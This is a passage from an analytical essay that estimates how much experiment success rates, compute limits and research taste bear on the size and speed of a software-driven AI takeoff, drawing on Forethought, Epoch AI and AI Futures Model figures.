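Sutskever and colleagues also found that momentum couldn't make up for badly chosen starting weights, and they suspect that such weights kept earlier researchers from seeing its value. They give the same explanation for the failure of earlier attempts to train deep networks directly, without layer-by-layer preparation. One missing technique can therefore cause several good ideas to be recorded as failures, and finding it can make them all work at once.

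Residual connections could have failed an early test for a different reason. In He and colleagues' 18-layer network, they reduced error only from 27.94% to 27.88%. A researcher who looked at final accuracy in networks of that size would have concluded that they did nothing, although they reduced error by 3.5 percentage points at 34 layers. He and colleagues also saw no advantage when the connection skipped just one layer.

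According to the Hugging Face post, people used to save compute by testing designs on small subsets of the data, assuming that the best design there would also be the best on the full dataset, but often it wasn't. The Universal Transformer's repeated layers are a more recent example of an idea that failed at first and later worked, though in that case the change that made it work was adding mixture of experts.

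Nobody knows how many recorded failures would work under present conditions, but suppose for illustration that 2% would. The short record, with five failures, would then probably contain no such ideas. The long record, with 495, would contain about ten, twice as many as worked originally. A long list of failures is therefore a reason to expect less from new ideas, but it also leaves more old ones worth retrying.

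Recovering those ten ideas would still require retesting all 495 failures, with a success rate of 2% compared with 1.2% for new ideas. This modest improvement is available only if someone kept a list of the failures. Since most researchers never wrote up their failures, complete logs from automated searches may be a better source of ideas to retry than the published record.

Survivorship bias affects these stories as well. Momentum's comeback is well known because it succeeded. Researchers have presumably retried many other old ideas that failed again, and those failures are rarely written up. Counting all the retries in Prime Intellect's August logs, not just the few that led to records, could help correct for this.

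Only part of this reserve counts as algorithmic overhang. An idea that failed because models used to be too small may work on the computers that companies already own. An idea that needs models 1,000 times larger than today's is part of the remaining supply, but developers can't use it until they have the hardware.

### Guessing the distance to the limit

Another way to estimate what is left is to ignore past attempts and ask how good AI software could possibly get. The best-known estimate comes from Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They estimate that training could become between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after AI can fully automate AI research. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this range runs from a million-fold to ten-quadrillion-fold.)

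They estimate that the human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime. They assume that training the first AI able to automate all AI research will take about 10²⁸ operations, and that this AI will then do as much useful work per operation as a human expert. The AI would therefore have learned 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

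This part depends heavily on the size of the training run. If 10²⁶ operations were enough, which is about the size Forethought gives for current runs, the gap would be only two orders of magnitude.

They then list ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than a brain does:

| Source of improvement | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| More training data than a person gets in a lifetime | 10× | 100,000× |
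| A larger share of relevant data | 3× | 10× |
| Better data | 3× | 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3× | 100× |
| Going beyond the variation between people | 3× | 10× |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3× | 30× |
| Better coordination between copies | 3× | 10× |
| Product | About 7,000× | About 9 × 10¹³× |

The products are about 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed extreme and might count some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match the brain gives a range of 6 to 16.

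The first row, which applies the Chinchilla rule to the brain, contributes four of the ten orders of magnitude between the low and high products. If the brain has 10¹⁴ connections and each counts as a weight, the rule gives a requirement of 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data. At one piece per second, a person gets only about 10⁹ in 30 years. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that a brain might follow a completely different rule. Counting each second of experience as one piece of data is also a rough guess, since a second of sight and sound contains much more information than one token of text.

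Critics asked why the ranges stop where they do. One asked why better learning algorithms should bring a gain of 3× to 30× and not 300× or three million, since known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. Davidson agreed that this item was especially speculative and that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in the model. He had asked various people for guesses and had others review the results. He still thought the exercise was informative, because it turned up several large improvements on the brain when it might have turned up none.

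Davidson and Houlden gave one reason to doubt their own estimate of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude: researchers had measured a gain of about two orders of magnitude in three years for models at the level of GPT-2, but had found no clear examples of much larger gains. A critic replied that the measured gain was a reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The estimate concerns how much better a model developers could train with a fixed amount of compute, and that might have more room to grow. Davidson accepted that this weakened his reason for doubt.

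Two similar estimates add little independent support. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, but it takes the part of that range beyond the level of the human brain from Davidson and Houlden. It differs from their estimate mainly in assuming a larger training run, of 10²⁹ operations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also compares language models with people and estimates a gap in learning efficiency of very roughly 100,000 times.

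Forethought's case is stronger for computer chips. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, which implies that conventional chips could eventually do about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ now. No similar law gives a limit for training software. Chan and colleagues say it's uncertain how much progress is possible before computational and physical limits stop it.

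### Why a hit rate hardly narrows the range

Estimates of algorithmic overhang concern how far a search could go in total, which a hit rate at one point in the search does not measure. Karpathy's 700 attempts made training 1.12 times as fast, a gain of 0.05 orders of magnitude. If the yield per attempt falls in proportion to the distance left, it would have fallen by 0.8% over the run with a limit initially six orders of magnitude away, and by 0.3% with a limit 16 orders away. The run's 20 successes are too few to detect that difference.

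Extrapolating the yield doesn't help either. If it stayed constant, the agent would need about 84,000 attempts to make training six orders of magnitude more efficient and 224,000 to gain 16 orders. At 12 attempts an hour on one chip, it would gain the first six in under ten months. That is absurd, so the yield must fall steeply at some point, but we can't tell from the log when.

Past progress is only slightly more informative. The reconstructed gain of 3,360× since 2012 is about 3.5 orders of magnitude, so even the low estimate requires more progress than the field has made since then. Most of that gain also depended on training runs getting larger.

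The retests and search logs also leave out much of what the estimate includes. They mostly cover changes to a model's design, optimizer and settings, but Davidson and Houlden also count better data as software. The three data rows make up about half of the low product and 60% of the high one, in orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although the two designs don't look very different. The essay suggests that most of these gains come from better data. Since the public version of autoresearch keeps its data fixed, its hit rate is not evidence of how many data improvements remain.

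## What success rates imply for the speed of a software-driven takeoff

A hit rate measured at one moment reveals little about how far AI software could improve, but it directly affects how fast software is improving at that moment:

growth in log software efficiency = attempts per unit of time × hit rate × log gain per success

Karpathy's agent made about 350 attempts a day. Of 700 attempts, 20 succeeded, with an average log gain of 0.0058 each. That works out to log growth of about 0.058 a day, which would double training speed every 12 days if the improvements never ran out.

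How a takeoff would go depends on how these factors change as software improves. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so suppose that the number of attempts grows as *S*^λ, where *S* is software efficiency. Improvements also get harder to find, so suppose that the yield per attempt falls as *S*^(−β). Then

growth rate = constant × *S*^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. Here *r* is the returns to software R&D, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To see why, suppose doubling research effort multiplies the number of attempts by 2^λ. Growth then stays steady if the yield falls by the same factor, which happens after λ/β doublings of efficiency.

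The initial hit rate is part of the constant, so it cancels out of the condition for acceleration. It affects only the pace.

Forethought's first paper on the subject, by Eth and Davidson (2025), illustrates this with a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same hardware can run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, though in reality some limit would stop them.

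Every paper in this example is a success. Suppose the AIs' success rate is a tenth of what was expected, so each AI needs ten months to produce a paper. In the accelerating case, the first three doublings then take 20, 15 and about 11 months, and the whole explosion takes 80 months instead of eight. It is still an explosion because each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last.

If the hit rate instead starts at the expected level but halves every time efficiency doubles, each doubling takes three times as many attempts as the last, rather than one and a half times as many, and progress slows down instead of accelerating. The same happens if the hit rate stays constant but the gain from each success halves with every doubling.

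### When the pace matters more than the threshold

People who debate takeoff often concentrate on whether *r* is above 1. But if *r* is close to 1, the pace can matter more.

Davidson and Houlden's later Forethought paper on the size of a software intelligence explosion uses median values that correspond to λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, so *r* is 1.2. Each doubling then takes about 97% (2^(−0.05)) as long as the last. If β is 0.375 instead, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 5% longer than the last. The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, would take in each case.

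| First doubling takes | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.6 months | 12.8 months |
| 3 months, because the hit rate is a third as high | 25.8 months | 38.3 months |

Crossing the threshold changes the time by a factor of about 1.5, while a threefold difference in the hit rate changes it by a factor of three. The threshold matters more over longer periods, or if *r* is far from 1. Eth and Davidson, who leave out the diminishing returns to parallel work, calculate that if *r* were 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the one before.

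Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. They count a year of progress as roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute. In their model, doubling the initial speed makes the whole explosion twice as fast, so these probabilities depend on the yield per attempt as well as on *r*.

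Their figures start from a recent software doubling time of three months and multiply that pace by an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32. That pace already reflects failed experiments, so cutting the figures because most experiments fail would count the failures twice. Cutting them would make sense if automated researchers failed more often than the people they replaced, for example because they tested ideas that people would have dropped.

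### From 1.4 to 1.2 by way of 4

Eth and Davidson cite Epoch AI's estimates of *r* for several fields:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

The estimate for computer vision ranges from 0.8 (5th percentile) to 2.4 (95th percentile). After allowing for kinds of progress these figures leave out, Eth and Davidson put *r* at about 1 to 4 for AI software today, and about 0.5 to 2 if the amount of hardware stopped growing.

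Davidson and Houlden reach their median of 1.2 by adjusting the figure for computer vision:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes better models possible | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| No growth in the size of the hardware | 1.7 |
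| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are guesses, which is why they use a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The starting point is based on the number of researchers, so it already includes past failures. A later fall in the success rate would show up in the last step, where they assume that *r* falls by a constant amount for each tenfold gain in efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. Nobody has checked that assumption against a record of attempts.

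Davidson and Houlden lower the figure from 3 to 1.7 to account for scale-dependent improvements. When hardware grows, researchers can find easy improvements that work only at the new scale, which they can't do with fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden multiply by 9/16 because one estimate of progress in image recognition gives a doubling time of nine months, while another, which holds the level of performance fixed, gives 16 months.

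Newer evidence from language models suggests a somewhat larger correction. In the experiment with public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, efficiency at small scale grew by 1.57× a year, which means it doubled about every 18.4 months. The usual estimate for language models is 8.4 months. Replacing 9/16 with 8.4/18.4 gives about 1.4 after this step and about 1.0 at the end, almost exactly on the threshold. This is only a rough check, because the models in that experiment were tiny and the benchmarks easy, but it shows that a small change in the correction can change the answer.

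### Scale-dependence can push the estimate either way

Ho, who worked on the 8.4-month estimate, argues in Epoch AI's newsletter for two corrections that point in opposite directions. The upward one would raise estimates of *r* several-fold, he says, because he now thinks the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, while earlier work on *r* used about threefold. The increase looks closer to twofold, because *r* counts doublings, and a tenfold gain contains only ln 10/ln 3 ≈ 2.1 times as many doublings as a threefold one.

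His other correction lowers *r*. If much of the measured progress came from training a few scale-dependent designs with more compute, researchers found fewer improvements for their effort than the figures suggest. Forethought's 2026 notes on scale-dependent algorithms illustrate the size of this effect with an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, in which efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, or 7.3 doublings instead of 14.4, so *r* would be about half as large.

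Taken at face value, the two corrections almost cancel (2.1 × 0.51 ≈ 1.1), but they rest on different data, and nobody has measured both effects together. Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before studying it, though he doesn't rule it out. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at roughly 15%. Davidson and Houlden's figures imply a 20% to 60% chance of a gain of that size.

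Ho also writes that existing models of the explosion don't explicitly treat larger training runs as a source of software progress. This criticism applies less to Davidson and Houlden, whose step from 3 to 1.7 roughly corrects for the same problem, though the correction could be too small. Forethought points out that nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer, and that without it the doubling time at fixed compute would be far longer. A forecaster who expects another change as large as the Transformer should therefore use a much higher *r* than one who doesn't.

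According to the notes, scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes new improvements available, a company that stopped adding chips at 10³² operations per training run might find many improvements that don't work at 10²⁷. The past would be a poor guide to how many, so a forecaster should be less confident that progress would be slow.

Larger gains are also easier to detect. In 2026, even a badly implemented Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, because it might be 100 times as efficient instead of 1,000 times. More compute could therefore raise the hit rate even if researchers' ideas got no better. Most forecasts omit this effect, which could matter a lot at the start of a takeoff but would stop growing if hardware stayed fixed.

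### Attempts that need large computers

Automation can multiply cheap attempts much more easily than expensive ones. Davidson and Houlden's model includes both labour and computing power:

research input = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

They also assume that extra researchers working in parallel get in one another's way, so that multiplying their number by *n* speeds up progress only as much as making each one *n*^0.6 times as fast. Suppose that AI replaces every researcher with 30 equally capable copies that each think 30 times as fast. The extra copies speed up progress by 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8 times and the faster thinking by 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5 times, or about 15 times in total. The same change would speed up progress about 230 times if experiments needed no computing power, and not at all if progress depended only on computing power.

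The same exponents decide whether progress accelerates. The table keeps β at 0.25.

| What limits research | λ | *r* | Pace after a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 0.6 | 2.4 | 11× the initial pace |
| Labour and compute equally | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4× |
| Compute only | 0 | 0 | 0.18× |

In the bottom row, the company makes the same number of attempts every year while the yield per attempt falls, so progress slows regardless of the hit rate.

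The value of β matters just as much, and Forethought derives its figure of 0.25 from its guesses about *r* and λ. METR's data on the NanoGPT speedrun are consistent with values from about 0 to about 0.6. At 0.6, progress wouldn't accelerate even if labour were the only limit.

The speed of a takeoff therefore depends heavily on how much computing power limits research. In a 2025 essay published by Epoch AI, Josephson argues that it limits research a lot. He and his colleagues combined three changes that help at small scale and got a gain of about 3.5× in a model with 165 million weights. Advances that need large models, chiefly the Transformer and its derivatives, have brought gains of 10× to 50× or more, and he guesses that these advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. One of his examples is multi-query attention, which saves memory. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they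 tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its value was not obvious until models grew.

Eth and Davidson answer that if efficiency improves, a test at a given level of performance needs less compute, and eventually a laptop might be able to train a model like GPT-3. The number of such tests would then grow in proportion to *S* even on fixed hardware. They add that researchers can extrapolate from small runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also remove bugs before a run, stop experiments as soon as the result was clear, or work on methods such as prompting that need little compute.

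These answers work best for improvements whose effect at large scale is predictable. A test that costs a thousandth as much as it used to still uses a small model, and some changes that help small models fail in larger ones. The GPT-4 predictions concerned how one design would scale, which is easier to predict than whether an untried design will beat it. But Josephson accepts part of the argument, because he thinks leading companies can find compute-dependent improvements with medium-sized experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, without a full-size run each time.

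A made-up example shows why it matters which stage a hit rate describes. Suppose that a small test costs one chip-hour and 3% of ideas pass it. Each idea that passes then needs a test costing 1,000 chip-hours, which half of them pass. A confirmed improvement costs

(1/0.03 + 1,000)/0.5 ≈ 2,070 chip-hours

Making the small tests free would cut costs by only about 3%, while choosing only ideas that pass the large test would cut them by half. In a company with costs like these, the 50% failure rate in large tests slows progress a lot, far more than the 97% failure rate in small ones. This doesn't apply to a search like Karpathy's, where the small test accounts for nearly all of the cost.

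AI researchers seem to think compute matters less than Forethought's median implies. Davidson and Houlden report that the AI 2027 forecasters, who wrote a scenario of rapid AI progress, asked researchers how much progress would slow with a tenth of the compute. The researchers expected it to be 40% slower, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.22. An exponent of 0.5 would make it 68% slower. But the researchers were probably thinking of an ordinary project with less compute, which is quite different from a company with hundreds of times more labour and the same chips.

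Davidson and Houlden's formula also allows enough labour to make up for any shortage of computing power. In the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by Lifland, Kokotajlo and others, it is harder to substitute one for the other, and even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only by a finite factor. The developers' 90% range for that factor is 2 to 201.

Training time could also slow a takeoff, since a new AI researcher can't start work until its training ends. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion but not prevent it. If training takes two months and efficiency improves 30-fold, a company could use a factor of three to shorten the next run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model.

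### Research taste has a ceiling of 35

Researchers with better taste get a higher yield per attempt because they pick experiments that are more likely to work or that bring larger gains when they do. If taste improved only the hit rate, its benefit would be limited because the hit rate can't exceed 100%. With 20 successes in 700 attempts, perfect foresight would raise the hit rate by a factor of 35, compared with a factor of 2 if half of all attempts already succeeded. A low hit rate therefore makes random search slow but leaves more room to improve by choosing experiments better.

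The AI Futures Model makes taste a separate factor:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

The model sets the median human researcher's taste at 1 and that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, at 3.7. If this difference came entirely from hit rate, and the median researcher's rate were 2.9%, the top researcher's would be 10.6%. On the same scale, an AI would need taste 8.4 standard deviations above the human median to reach a 100% hit rate, about 35 times the median researcher's. It's unclear whether the scale is meaningful that far out. The model's definition of taste also includes choosing experiments with larger gains, so taste can exceed a factor of 35, although the model has its own limit on it.

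Suppose that taste improves along with software, growing as *S*^*m*. The condition for acceleration becomes λ + *m* > β, and if *m* alone exceeds β, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of attempts. With Lifland's settings, this happens in 38% of simulations. His median simulation takes five years to get from AI that automates coding to superintelligence. His own median forecast is two years and Kokotajlo's is 1.5, because both give weight to considerations outside the model.

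A ceiling of 35 allows 5.1 doublings of the hit rate. If *m* were 0.3, taste would reach that ceiling after about 17 doublings of software efficiency, a gain of roughly 100,000 times. If the hit rate started at 50%, taste would reach its ceiling after only a tenfold gain in efficiency. So taste could sustain an explosion for much longer if most attempts fail today, provided the failures are predictable.

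Suppose an AI scores every idea, and the scores of good and bad ideas follow two bell curves of equal width. A company tests only the ideas that score higher than 99% of the bad ones. The gain from this screening depends on how often a randomly chosen good idea scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one.

| Picks the good idea | Share of good ideas tested | Hit rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
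| 50% of the time (guessing) | 1% | 2.9% | 1× |
| 64% | 3% | 9% | 3× |
| 77% | 10% | 23% | 8× |
| 90% | 30% | 47% | 17× |

The middle two rows match the accuracy of Wen and colleagues' trained predictors on unpublished ideas (64%) and on the main test pairs (77%). The comparison is loose because not every pair contained one good and one useless idea. Still, even a modest ability to predict which ideas will work helps a lot if an AI can produce ideas easily and reject nearly all of them. At 77% accuracy, it would have to consider about 80 ideas for each one it tested and would reject nine good ideas in ten, which is a problem only if good ideas are scarce. The agent in Karpathy's run also chose which ideas to try, so its results may already reflect some of this gain.

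Estimates of how much AI would speed up research depend heavily on the AI's research taste. AI 2027 forecast a 5-fold speed-up from an AI that matches the best human programmers and a 417-fold speed-up from one that is better than any human researcher. The second figure is about 83 times the first, and a higher hit rate could explain at most a factor of 35. The forecast must therefore also depend on larger gains per success, cheaper experiments or more work done at once.

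### Do AI systems choose better than people?

The evidence conflicts. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that AI can learn to predict the outcomes of experiments better than people can, at least on questions like those it trained on.

People did better than AI models in a newer test. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them. Baig, Joren and Benton used the scores to build 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher clearly preferred one to the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models were within the range expected from guessing.

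With 92 pairs, the uncertainty in a score is about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. Its score rose from 48% when it reasoned briefly to 60% when it reasoned at length. Some models' stated probabilities changed by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had inspired it, despite instructions not to.

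The human score of 77% covers only cases where the choice seemed clear. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher was very confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Without that filter, and before researchers discussed the proposals, agreement was 53%, barely better than chance, so experts often disagree about which research is promising.

More importantly, nobody ran the proposed experiments. An AI that agreed perfectly with the researchers would share their mistakes, and one that predicted results better than they did could score low. Wen and colleagues compared predictions with actual results, which is closer to the hit rate in the growth equation. But their pairs also came largely from published research, so neither test shows how well an AI would choose among thousands of new changes to a large model's training.

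Taste may also be hard to maintain. Researchers and AI systems learn it from experiments, including failed ones, and those lessons may apply less well to the next generation of models. A company that runs few large experiments has few chances to learn which ideas work at large scale, so limited computing power may slow the improvement of taste as well as the testing of ideas.

### What Google DeepMind has reported

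If automation were already raising the number of attempts or their success rate, AI companies should be among the first to notice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It adds that AI is taking over parts of the work but humans remain involved.

The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic the following month. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he attributed the laboratory's growing capabilities in large part to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini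 models.

The two statements could both be true. AI could contribute a lot to each new model without making the whole process much faster, particularly if large training runs limit the pace. Things may also have changed between October and late November. The October finding is the better evidence on speed because it comes from a formal risk assessment and addresses the question directly. Kavukcuoglu's remark is more recent, but it doesn't quantify any speedup, and a company has commercial reasons to describe its progress this way.

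Neither statement includes a count of attempts or successes, which would help explain the result. If AI had doubled the number of experiments without changing the rate of progress, the average experiment would have yielded half as much. That could mean that the agents test weaker ideas than people do, or that the remaining improvements are harder to find. These explanations lead to very different forecasts, because better agents would fix the first problem but might do little about the second.

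The agents' taste in experiments matters more because they control computing power. When chips are scarce, each experiment an agent chooses replaces one a person would have chosen. An agent whose ideas fail more often than a person's could therefore slow research down, even if its labour were free.
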